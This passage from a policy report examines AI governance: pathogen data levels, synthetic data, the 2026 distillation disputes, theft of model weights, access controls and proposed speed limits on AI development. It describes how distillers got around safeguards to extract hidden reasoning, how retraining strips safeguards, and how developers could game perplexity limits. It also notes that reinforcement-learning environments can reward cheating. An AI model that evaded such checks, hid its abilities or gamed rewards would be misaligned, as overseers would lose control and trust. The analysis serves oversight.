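| 3 | How human viruses spread, cause disease and resist immunity or treatment | Approved projects, in a secure computing environment |
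| 4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that are more dangerous than natural ones | Pre-screened users, in a secure computing environment |

Like the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention, the levels place the heaviest burdens on a small group of items. Unlike most lists of dangerous germs, they classify data by what a model could learn from it as well as by the organism it describes.

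At the top two levels, scientists would submit code to run on the data instead of downloading the data, and staff would check the results before releasing them. Medical researchers already work with patient records this way, for instance through OpenSAFELY in England, but nobody has shown that it works for large AI training runs. The weights of a model trained on the most hazardous data would also carry some of what the model learned. Bloomfield and colleagues would therefore stop researchers from taking the raw weights out of the secure environment, which makes the data control a control on the model as well.

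One proposal is for Congress to create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the classification within a guaranteed time. Scientists could appeal to an independent body. The rules would bind private companies too, unlike many American biosafety rules, which apply only to institutions that accept money from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research. If Congress didn't act, the NIH could start by attaching conditions to its grants.

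According to Lawfare, most of the data in the higher levels comes from the United States. That is encouraging on the question of whether there are few suppliers, since one government could regulate much of the supply. But that share could fall quickly if strict American rules pushed the work abroad. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system will last only if every country with major biology laboratories adopts similar rules.

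Some of the technical safeguards they list are also far from ready. Watermarks in genetic data don't reliably survive editing or laboratory work. Hiding sensitive data from the researchers who are analysing them may prove impossible.

### Objections and replies

Scientists worry most about delay, because data that could help someone design a more dangerous virus can also help design a vaccine. NIH committees can take months to decide who may see human genetic data, and researchers complain that some decisions look arbitrary. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) examines how the levels would have worked in the first weeks of the pandemic.

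Bloomfield and colleagues reply that most data would stay open, and that officials should lift the restrictions for any virus causing a significant outbreak. But someone has to recognise the outbreak first. Scientists published the genome of the COVID-19 virus almost three weeks before the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, and vaccine developers started work at once. An exemption that depended on an official declaration would have come too late. One that applied automatically to any new human infection would be safer for public health, though it would exempt some of the data the levels are meant to protect.

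A second objection is that the dangerous data is already public. As Axios puts it, high-risk data can't be recalled once it reaches the open web. For this reason, the proposal covers only newly created data. At level 1, restricting new viral sequences would do little about known viruses because so many sequences are already public. Restrictions are more promising at levels 3 and 4 because the experiments are expensive and much of the data doesn't exist yet.

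That reply assumes models need this kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of what a virus does to be especially important, because living things are too complicated to predict these effects from genes alone. They also note that several models already predict from sequences alone how well a virus will survive and reproduce. If larger models can do this for the most worrying traits, the experiments at levels 3 and 4 will no longer be a chokepoint. In *The time window before biological AI spreads*, Trump, Groff-Vindman and Cummings (2026) raise the related possibility that large collections of data on unregulated organisms could add up to a dangerous ability. Classifying each dataset separately would not catch this.

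Users can also supply the missing knowledge when they ask a question. O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models 1,000 questions, each with the summary of a scientific paper that contained the answer, and the models did well. A safeguard added later, which disrupts a model's handling of dangerous subjects, helped, but no defence they tried stopped users who both supplied the knowledge and retrained the model. An AI agent that searches the web could find such papers itself.

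They reply that someone who can find the right paper could simply read it. We can't tell from the experiment whether reading it would be enough, because the researchers chose questions that a non-expert could easily answer using the summary. The main worry is a paper that a non-expert can find but not understand, which a model with good general knowledge of biology might explain.

A company that keeps its weights on its own servers could even use this weakness to its advantage, by training a model on filtered data and connecting it to a restricted library only for vetted scientists. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because whoever downloads the model decides what material to give it.

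## Can synthetic data and copied model outputs replace controlled data?

Synthetic data can replace much of the general text used to train frontier models, and training on a stronger model's outputs can save a less advanced developer a great deal of research and computing. Neither can replace laboratory measurements that nobody has made. Generating data also requires chips, and often access to a better model than the developer's own. Controls on data therefore tend to increase developers' need for chips and finished models, the other two control points.

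### Four ways to make training data

The simplest way to make synthetic data is to have a model rewrite real documents. A developer gives the model a document, such as a messy web page, and asks for a new version in the style of an encyclopedia article, a tutorial or a list of questions and answers. The facts come mostly from the original, so one document yields several training texts that present much the same facts in different words.

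Generating new text starts from much less source material. In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) had a model write textbook chapters, with explanations, examples and exercises, from keywords and outlines taken from web pages. Both the facts and the mistakes in these chapters come from the model's weights.

A model can also practise on problems whose answers a program can check. It attempts a mathematics or programming problem many times, and the program compares each answer with the known one, runs the code on test cases or verifies the proof. The developer then rewards the successful attempts or adds them to the training set. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported that this practice had raised a model's score on an American mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71%, with no human-written solutions to imitate at that stage. A model trained this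 way can surpass the people or models it first learned from, because the program checks its answers independently of them. But the method needs a program that can check answers reliably, which most subjects lack.

The last method is distillation, in which a "student" model trains on the answers of a stronger "teacher" model. The most valuable answers include the teacher's reasoning, because the student can then learn how to reach a conclusion as well as the conclusion itself. Developers routinely distil their own large models into cheaper ones.

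### Two worries from 2024

Pablo Villalobos and colleagues forecast in 2024 that developers would use up the stock of public human text between 2026 and 2032. The supply of text was growing too slowly to keep up with compute. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (Kim, Kotha and colleagues, 2025) reports that web text grows by about 3% a year, while the compute spent on pre-training grows fourfold. After five years at those rates, developers would have about 1,000 times as much compute but only 16% more text.

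Ilia Shumailov and colleagues warned the same year that synthetic data, the obvious remedy, could ruin the models trained on it. They trained a model on real text, had it generate a new dataset, trained the next model on that, and repeated the process. Each generation lost some of the rarer content until the output became nonsense, a process they called model collapse.

Matthias Gerstgrasser and colleagues replied that the collapse came from discarding the real text in each round. When they kept the real text and added the synthetic text to it, the error stopped growing. Their setup is closer to what companies do, since no developer has a reason to delete its original data. Later researchers have mostly studied how much synthetic text to mix in.

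### When does synthetic text help?

Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with up to 3 billion weights each, on different mixtures of real and synthetic text. They measured how well each model predicted text it had not seen.

| Training text | Compared with web text alone |
|---|---|
| One-third rewritten | Same error 5 to 10 times faster, with large datasets |
| All rewritten | No faster |
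| One-third textbook-style | Better after about 20 billion tokens, but less so for larger models |
| Two-thirds textbook-style | Worse |
| All textbook-style | Much worse |

The researchers found no sign of collapse with rewritten text. Mixtures with textbook-style text did show patterns that the theory of collapse predicts, even after only one round of generation. Larger models didn't reliably generate better training text than one with about 8 billion weights.

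The five- to tenfold speed-up probably overstates what a leading developer would gain. Kang and colleagues compared their mixtures with unfiltered web text, which rewriting can improve a lot, and didn't count the compute used for rewriting.

*Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints* (Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) does count the compute used to generate rewrites as part of a fixed budget, and estimates what share of the training set should then be rewrites. For predicting general web text, the best share rose from under 10% in a run of 3 × 10^18 FLOP to 32% in a run of 10^22 FLOP. The original text came from educational web pages that other researchers had already selected for quality. Rewriting also helped on a different filtered collection, but by less.

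The model from the largest run predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, with about a tenth of the training compute. It was slightly worse on average because it did badly on code. So the rewriter's ability doesn't limit the model's, at least at this scale. But the run's compute was only a thousandth of the EU's 10^25 FLOP threshold, and the same proportions may not hold for a frontier model.

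For mathematics and code, the best training set contained only rewritten text. The rewriting model had learned from better mathematics and code than the web pages contained, which helps explain the result. Some of what it had learned ended up in the rewritten text, so the rewriting was partly distillation. This could undermine the filtering of dangerous material from training data. A developer might remove thousands of papers on dangerous viruses, then reintroduce some of their content by using a rewriting model that was trained on them.

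A second experiment by Roberts and colleagues mostly rules out the possibility that the gains came only from a stronger model's knowledge. They limited themselves to 5 billion tokens of real text and trained each rewriter on that text alone, apart from brief instruction-following training on 1,000 documents rewritten by a stronger model. Each rewriter was the same size as the model trained on its rewrites. Training on a mixture of real text and rewrites beat the best result from real text alone at every size tested, up to 3 billion weights. A developer with little data and hardly any help from a stronger model can therefore get more out of that data.

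Rewriting the same documents repeatedly has limited benefit. In *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2026) had a model rewrite each of 164,000 web documents up to 32 times. This helped a small model as much as having 1.48 times the real text, and the gains had almost stopped by 32 rewrites. The rewrites averaged 708 tokens, so it took about 3.7 billion generated tokens to match the benefit of 96 million real ones. Joining all the versions of a document into one long text raised the multiple from 1.48 to 1.64. Inserting generated explanations between the parts of the original raised it to 1.80.

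### Learning more from the same text

Developers can also change how a model learns instead of making more text. *Pre-training under infinite compute*, by Kim and colleagues, studies training with no limit on compute but only 200 million tokens of data. DeepSeek used 14.8 trillion tokens for V3. Normally, a model trained too many times on the same text starts to memorise it and gets worse at predicting other text.

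They delayed this with much stronger weight decay, which keeps pulling the weights towards zero and so discourages memorising. The best value for their largest models was about 30 times the usual one. They also trained several models separately and averaged their predictions, which worked better than training one larger model.

Together, these methods would match the standard approach with 5.17 times less data. This figure estimates the limit as the number and size of the models approach infinity, so no real developer will reach it. In a more practical test on mathematical text, a group of models trained on 4 billion tokens beat a model given ordinary training on 73 billion. Distilling eight models into one kept 83% of the benefit, so users wouldn't have to run all eight.

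Reaching that result takes a lot of compute. Eight models that each read a text 16 times need 128 times as much training compute as one model of the same size that reads it once. The approach is a poor choice for a rival state with plenty of text and too few chips. It makes more sense for a rich developer that has run out of good data on a narrow subject.

### What models can't generate

Synthetic data is still a poor substitute for the measurements at the top of the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels. A model can restate what people have written and draw new conclusions from it, but it can't observe how a new virus variant behaves in an animal. Checking a biological prediction may also take months in a secure laboratory, whereas a program can check a mathematical proof in seconds.

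Synthetic data is also weak on rare facts. Microsoft's researchers trained their phi models largely on generated text, but Kang and colleagues note that these researchers acknowledged such text has limited grounding in fact and can make a model more likely to invent things. In Kang and colleagues' own experiments, ordinary web text also covered a wider vocabulary than the synthetic sets.

Distillation may partly make up for missing specialist data by passing on general reasoning. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says that in the company's own research, distilling a frontier model helped a student model towards dangerous biological and cyber abilities, even when the copied exchanges contained little about either subject. The report gives no figures for this, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping distillation. But the claim is plausible, because a student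 that reasons better can make more use of a scientific paper someone gives it.

### What a trillion tokens costs

Roberts and colleagues estimate the cost of rewriting with a simple rule. For each of its weights, a model performs about 2 FLOP for every token it reads and 2 more for every token it writes. Training takes 6 per token. If each rewrite is as long as its source, a model with 3 billion weights needs this much compute to produce a trillion tokens:

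(2 + 2) × (3 × 10^9) × 10^12 = 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP

An H100 running at 40% of its top speed performs about 3.4 × 10^19 FLOP a day, so 100 of them would finish in three and a half days. The table repeats the calculation for larger models. The largest, like DeepSeek's V3, uses 37 billion weights for each token.

| Weights used per token | Compute for a trillion tokens | Time on 100 H100s | Share of V3's training compute |
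|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 3.5 days | 0.4% |
| 8 billion | 3.2 × 10^22 FLOP | 9 days | 1% |
| 37 billion | 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP | 43 days | 4.5% |

At $2 per chip-hour, renting the chips would cost from about $17,000 for the smallest model to about $208,000 for the largest. The smallest may often be enough, because *BeyondWeb* (2025) found that the rewriter's size matters fairly little. Roberts and colleagues report that in that research the benefit of a larger rewriter levelled off at around 3 billion weights.

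These times are optimistic, because memory speed often limits how fast a chip can generate text. Data generation therefore suits the H20 and Huawei's chips, and chip controls based mainly on processing power restrict it less than they restrict training.

Chip controls would hardly limit rewriting in any case, because a hundred chips is well below the roughly 760 H100s that a Chinese company may use in a foreign data centre under the November 2026 rule. Answering practice problems can take much more computation. If the 37-billion-weight model makes ten attempts for every one worth keeping, producing a trillion useful tokens takes 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP, not counting the computation needed to read the questions. That is more than a fifth of what DeepSeek used to train V3.

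When a developer distills a model through another company's service, that company runs the teacher model on its own chips, and the developer pays for the tokens. A Chinese developer that buys answers from an American model is therefore in effect using American chips that it couldn't import. At an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, a trillion tokens would cost $10 million. A distiller wants far fewer than that, so the obstacle is getting and keeping access to the teacher, not the price.

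Developers can avoid that obstacle by using an open-weight model as the teacher, because nobody can revoke their access to it. Limits on access to closed models therefore mainly protect the abilities that open-weight models haven't yet matched, which are also the ones competitors most want to copy.

### The distillation disputes of 2026

The accusations multiplied in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies were using "sophisticated, multi-stage pipelines" to copy American models, according to Yusuf Mahmood's written testimony to the same committee. Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model, according to Lawfare. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude.

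In an April memo, Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, also accused groups based mostly in China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). In September the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai in a joint advisory. Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) puts the alleged total at billions of tokens since 2024.

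Anthropic published its most detailed figures the same month. The daily averages below are calculated from its totals, because the periods differ so much.

| Developer | Period in 2026 | Exchanges with Claude | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | 12.1 million | 860,000 |
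| Zhipu (Z.ai) | 17 days in June and July | 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | 400,000 | 20,000 |

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude in China, so most of this traffic allegedly came through proxy services, which open accounts with false identities and stolen cards. Anthropic also accuses Moonshot and DeepSeek of secretly passing their own customers' requests to Claude and saving the replies as training data. Some of those customers thought they were using Moonshot's Kimi model but received Claude's answers. SenseTime allegedly bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data vendors. Martindale (2026) points out in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* that this trade is harder to stop than direct attacks because the final buyer never needs an account.

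China's embassy in Washington called the White House's claim "pure slander", according to PC Gamer. China's commerce ministry said the American charges had no basis in fact or law, as reported in Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026). None of the six companies in the advisory answered requests for comment, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

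Tian Feng, a former dean of SenseTime's research institute, gave a more substantial reply in Chen and Zhang (2026), *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance*. He said that distillation is common across the industry and that the Americans are trying to "kick away the ladder". Anthropic agrees that distillation is a legitimate method, but it objects to fake accounts, secrecy and copying without permission. Tian's point about common practice doesn't address those objections.

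The evidence for large-scale copying is fairly strong, because three American companies and three government agencies describe similar behaviour in detail. But it is weaker than independent confirmation, because the companies compete with those they accuse, outsiders can't inspect their logs, and the agencies may have relied partly on the same companies.

How much the copying helped is much less clear. A provider can count the questions it received, but it can't measure how much the answers improved someone else's model. The advisory calls distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how the six companies develop models. It also says that DeepSeek's $5.6 million training cost leaves out the data it obtained this way. That is a fair addition to the figure's other omissions, but it doesn't show that V3 would have failed without that data.

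### How providers and governments responded

Anthropic now looks for networks of related accounts, blocks requests that look like distillation and can require suspicious users to prove their identity. It also shows users a summary of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text, which makes copied answers less useful for training. Distillers have adapted, much as makers of designer precursors have. One laboratory sent more than 12,000 test requests, each using a different trick to extract the hidden reasoning, then used the few tricks that worked in a larger campaign. When Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it linked to Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second set of accounts.

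The Zhipu case suggests that stronger safeguards can work, but that one company can't solve the problem alone. According to Anthropic, its safeguards led Zhipu to give up trying to copy the cyber abilities of the Fable model and switch to an older Claude model and another American company's best model. What a distiller can get therefore depends largely on the provider with the weakest protection, just as drug makers could get cold medicine from countries with looser rules.

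The White House has promised to share information with American developers and help them coordinate. The September advisory also suggests that providers subtly alter the answers they give to suspected distillers, without telling them. The Next Web objects that customers wrongly suspected of distilling would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. That is a serious problem for a paid service, and it would affect the heavy users whom detection systems are most likely to confuse with distillers.

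The US government has held back from some harsher measures. In June, a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to them, but the administration delayed the listing to avoid friction with Beijing (Stan, 2026, *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*). China has warned of countermeasures if the United States tries to restrict its models. At the end of September, OpenAI made a new accusation that Moonshot had distilled models (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

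By November, Chinese developers were losing access to chips and model outputs at the same time. The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* describes the American government and American AI companies closing off methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. Moonshot usually leaves about six months between major releases. It expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If that forecast is right, even a company accused of copying Claude 23 million times in three months still depends heavily on chips it owns or rents.

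## Can control be placed on the finished model?

A government can control a finished model fairly well while its weights stay on the developer's servers, and hardly at all once someone has published or stolen them. Until then, the developer can check who its customers are, monitor their requests and cut them off, or it can decide not to release the model. It is harder to decide which models are dangerous enough to hold back, because nobody has a reliable measure of what a model can do.

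### Keeping the weights from thieves

Someone who steals a model's weights gets the result of the whole training run and can use it without the filters on the developer's servers. The theft may also go unnoticed, because the developer still has the original.

*Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024), a report from the American think tank RAND, describes 38 ways to steal weights, such as bribing employees or tampering with hardware. It defines five security levels, each by the strongest attack a developer's defences should stop.

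| Level | Attacker | Typical effort |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateur | One person, several days, up to $1,000 |
| 2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| 3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million |
| 4 | Leading state agency, routine operation | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| 5 | Most capable states, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

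Level 3 security would keep a model from most small groups, but a rival state could plausibly mount an attack that takes level 4 or 5 to stop. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues thought that no company could yet reach level 5 and that companies would need help from national security agencies to do so.

Model weights are hard to secure because customers need to use the model. Every data centre that runs it for them needs a copy of the weights, and engineers need some access to fix faults. Nevo and colleagues recommend storing the weights on as few systems as possible and giving few people access to them.

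Another defence relies on the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, takes up 1,000 gigabytes. If a data centre sends out ten billion tokens of answers a day, or about 40 gigabytes of text, and the developer caps outgoing traffic at 50 gigabytes a day, a thief has at most 10 gigabytes a day to use and needs at least 100 days to copy the model. Anthropic said in May 2025 that it had begun limiting outgoing traffic in this way. The cap does not prevent someone from copying the weights to a hard drive and carrying it out of the building.

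In two well-known leaks, the weights got out through people who had the developer's permission to hold a copy. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and about a week later someone posted it on the message board 4chan. In January 2024 the French developer Mistral confirmed that an employee of one of its customers had leaked a model. Both models were weak by today's standards, but the leaks suggest that a developer who wants to share a model with selected users should keep the weights and let those users send the model questions.

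### The short life of classification 4E091

In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security added model weights to the US export-control list, under classification 4E091. The classification covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, unless the developer had published the weights. Sending a copy abroad would have required a licence, with exemptions for companies based in the United States and its closest partners.

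The classification was part of the AI Diffusion Rule, so the government never enforced it. The Bureau formally removed it on 19 November 2026, as Morrison Foerster reports.

Exempting published weights was hard to avoid, since officials can't license the export of a file that anyone can download. But the odd result was that a company would have needed permission to send its weights to one customer in India but not to post them online for everyone.

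The FLOP threshold would also have missed most of Anthropic's recent models. In December 2026 Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken less than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many had taken far less. They included models that had advanced the frontier, according to *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), an article from the Chinese technology site 机器之心.

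In June 2026, the Commerce Department restricted two models by name, Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Naming models avoids having to choose a threshold, but officials must know what a model can do before naming it, and each order takes its developer by surprise.

### Controlling who can use a model

Checking customers' identities is harder when they use a model than when they train one. Few companies rent thousands of chips for a training run, and they are easy to identify. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, points out that checks on use must handle huge numbers of small requests, many generated by software. A determined user can also spread requests over many accounts, as the distillers who allegedly copied Claude did.

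Developers can also monitor what users ask and what the model answers. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), Sharma, Tong and colleagues at Anthropic trained small models to read each question and answer and block those about dangerous subjects such as chemical weapons. They tested these filters on 10,000 artificial attempts to trick a Claude model into answering, and the share that succeeded fell from 86% to 4.4%. The filters added about 24% to the cost of running the model and refused only slightly more harmless requests. But someone who can keep trying may need only one success, so the developer also has to notice repeated attempts and ban the account.

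Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict the use of models, based mainly on documents from four large providers. The technology behind 15 of them is already in commercial use, though it may not be good enough for a regulator to rely on. Ansari judged the methods ready only where the company running the model cooperates and the user has limited skills, and found none adequate against a state that runs the model itself. These are one researcher's ratings, though a second person who checked seven agreed on five and was one step more cautious on the other two.

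Close monitoring also reduces users' privacy. Ansari notes that reading individual requests is much more intrusive than recording that a company did a training run. A lawyer or a doctor may have good reasons to keep a question private, and a regulator who wants access to the logs would have to overcome that objection.

Staged release limits the number of people a developer has to watch. The developer first uses a new model internally, then opens it to outside testers, then selected customers, and finally the public. It can stop or go back at any stage, as long as it keeps the weights to itself.

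Anthropic has restricted access to its Mythos models. In April 2026 it gave the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, to several large technology companies and more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. The model was unusually good at finding security flaws, and Anthropic wanted these organisations to fix theirs before attackers had a similar model. Anthropic has since offered its Fable models to the public and kept the Mythos models for a narrower group.

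Google also limited its Gemini 4 Carbon model to selected users when it released the model on 28 October. Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, ranked it first on its index that day (*Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1*, 2026), so outsiders could learn roughly how capable it was before most people could use it. But a company may limit a release for reasons other than safety, such as lacking the chips to serve everyone or wanting to charge its best customers more.

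Companies make these decisions themselves and can reverse them when a competitor releases something similar. The decisions also don't restrict a company's own use of its models. 机器之心 reports that Anthropic's published figures include three unreleased models, from August, September and November 2026, and that the November model is markedly more capable than Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. A law that applied only at release would not cover any of the three.

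### What is left after publication

Once people have downloaded a model's weights, the developer can publish a corrected version and ask websites to take down the old one, but it can't delete the downloaded copies. Some safeguards remain more effective than others after the weights are released.

| Safeguard | After the weights are public |
|---|---|
| Filters and bans on the developer's servers | Don't apply to people who run their own copy |
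| Training the model to refuse | Further training can remove it quickly |
| Leaving dangerous material out of the training data | Lasts longer, but users can add the material back |
| Licence terms | Bind only users whom the developer can find and sue |
| Checks by cloud companies that host the model | Still apply to their own customers |

Data filtering is therefore the most useful safeguard that a developer can build into an open-weight model, although the experiments described earlier show it is far from permanent. The cloud companies' checks matter because many people would rather rent a large open-weight model than buy the chips to run it. Ansari agrees that such outside controls can survive the retraining that removes a model's internal safeguards. But a government or a well-funded gang can buy its own hardware, and developers keep producing smaller models that run on ordinary computers.

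Defenders of open weights point to several benefits. A hospital can run a model on its own computers without sending patient records to another company. Researchers can inspect and alter the weights, as the data-filtering researchers did when they tested whether retraining would undo a safeguard. Small companies can adapt a model without paying its developer for every answer. Nobody else can switch off a user's copy, so users would not lose access as Anthropic's customers did during the 18-day shutdown in June.

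Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) argued in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* that the risk of open models should be judged against what people can already do with search engines, closed models and other tools. They call the difference the marginal risk, and found that most studies of misuse had not measured it. In July 2024 the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration reached a similar conclusion in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, and recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act, but not yet restrict the publication of model weights.

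This was a reasonable position in 2024, when open-weight models could do much less. The same reasoning implies that a restriction is most useful against the first open-weight model with a dangerous ability, because that model adds far more risk than the tenth. A government can prevent that first release only if every other country with capable developers does the same. The best open-weight models now come from China and are only months behind the leading closed models, so an American ban on publishing weights would mostly restrict developers who are further behind.

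Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, have disagreed about open-source AI and China all year, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, a technology and investment newsletter. Both have a commercial interest, since Anthropic sells access to closed models and Nvidia sells chips to anyone who wants to run an open one.

### China's draft controls

China may soon have more control over what its developers publish. On 16 October 2026 its commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that a company would need a licence to deploy a restricted model overseas, but not to let foreigners use it through a website, an app or a programming interface.

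The draft exempts technology that is already public through open-source releases or papers, and would create a simpler licensing procedure for open-source exports. That procedure seems to mean that officials could review some new models before their developers publish them, though how strictly is unknown. The ministry says that most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that the controls are partly meant to prevent misuse. Until the final list takes effect, exporters must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

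Like 4E091, the draft does not control published weights, and it covers copies of a model but not the model's answers. By contrast, the American order in June also covered foreigners who only wanted to use Claude online. China's approach is much easier for a company to follow, but it cannot stop a foreign user who needs only an account.

### Waiting before a model helps build the next

In late 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to propose controls based on what models can do. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for a law on frontier developers. Developers would have to assess the risks of their models, submit to outside tests and audits, accept evaluators who work inside the company with much the same access as its staff, and observe a speed limit on using AI to improve AI. The government could also slow frontier development, including by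 blocking training it considered too risky. Amodei rejects a general pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

Under the speed limit, a developer that trained a model more capable than any before it would have to wait before using it to improve future models. Amodei suggests 60 to 90 days. The limit is meant to keep recursive self-improvement, in which each model quickly builds a better one, from moving faster than people can follow. METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026).

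Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, which Häggström (2026) calls hopelessly inadequate in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. Häggström assumes for the sake of argument that six more generations of Claude would separate the start of self-improvement from a critical level of ability. Six waits of 14 days add up to 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days add up to 12 to 18 months, a much more useful delay for people trying to understand what each model can do.

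The longer wait could also force developers to rely on an older generation of models to help develop new ones. Anthropic's three unreleased models date from August, September and November, so a new one seems to arrive every month or two. Each model could still do much of the work on its successor after a 14-day wait, but after a 90-day wait the successor might already be finished.

Enforcement would depend on the evaluators inside each company. Anthropic's commitment covers research "aimed at improving the capabilities of future AI models", but allows the new model to be used for other work. The two are hard to separate, because a tool that helps engineers find faults in their code speeds up every project they work on. An outsider could not tell from a data centre's power use which project a model was helping with, but someone with access to the company's logs might.

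Anthropic has also delayed the pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, to January. Amodei says the company moved staff to security during the delay and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The number means little unless we know how serious the issues were, but it does suggest that a company short of time leaves a lot of security work undone. That matters if the company holds model weights that a state would like to steal.

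Terry (2026) writes in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* that Amodei's proposals have had a "chilly reception outside Anthropic". Parekh notes that Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January, which may change the proposals' prospects.

### A limit on prediction error

OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, signed by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, calls for evolving limits on how far AI's abilities may surpass people's. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before going beyond each limit. Downes (2026), in a short commentary of the same title, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, but the proposal does leave open where the limits would be and who would decide when to raise them.

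The suggested measure is perplexity. A developer gives the model a text it has never seen and records the probability that the model assigned to each word or part of a word that actually came next. For N of these tokens with probabilities p₁ to p_N:

Log-perplexity = −(ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_N) ÷ N

Log-perplexity is the pre-training loss that developers have tracked for years, and perplexity is *e* raised to that power. A model that always gives the right token a probability of one in four has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing at random among four options. A better model has a lower perplexity.

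Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argues that most of a model's abilities come from learning to predict text, so perplexity alone is an informative measure of progress. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) acknowledges that perplexity has stayed useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. It also has a clear advantage over a FLOP count, because when a better algorithm makes the base model more capable with the same compute, perplexity falls but the FLOP total doesn't change. A METR employee quoted by Mowshowitz prefers perplexity to compute for this reason.

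Pachocki published OpenAI's figures for 13 models, measured on the company's private code. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, calculate that log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and has since fallen by about 0.156 a year, seven times as fast. The exact ratio is uncertain with so few models, but the acceleration shows how hard it would be to choose a limit. If developers had agreed to stop after a further fall of 0.05, they would have reached that limit in more than two years at the old rate, but in about four months at the new one.

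### Why perplexity makes a poor limit on its own

Kaplan gives three objections. The most important is that perplexity leaves out reinforcement learning. *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (凤凰网科技, 2026) reports Kaplan's comparison of four OpenAI models, which used a combined score from many tests.

| Model | Pre-training loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Almost the same as o1 | 127 |
| o1 | Almost the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
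| GPT-4.5 | Lower than o3 | 137 |
| o3 | Higher than GPT-4.5 | 149 |

A limit on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3, although o3 was the more capable model.

Kaplan also argues that developers could easily game the measure. A company could change its training so that the model scored worse on prediction without becoming less useful. *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an extreme example. A model that never produces the letter Z could still be extremely capable, but because it assigns Z a probability of zero, its perplexity on any text containing a Z is infinite. An auditor would spot that trick at once but might miss a subtler one. A company may also have an innocent reason for a change, such as switching to predicting several tokens at a time because that works better. Auditors would need to read the training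 code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

The third objection is that a limit on pre-training would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers riskier. Developers do this training in artificial environments, and a badly designed one can reward cheating. Anthropic has thousands of these environments, and says it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

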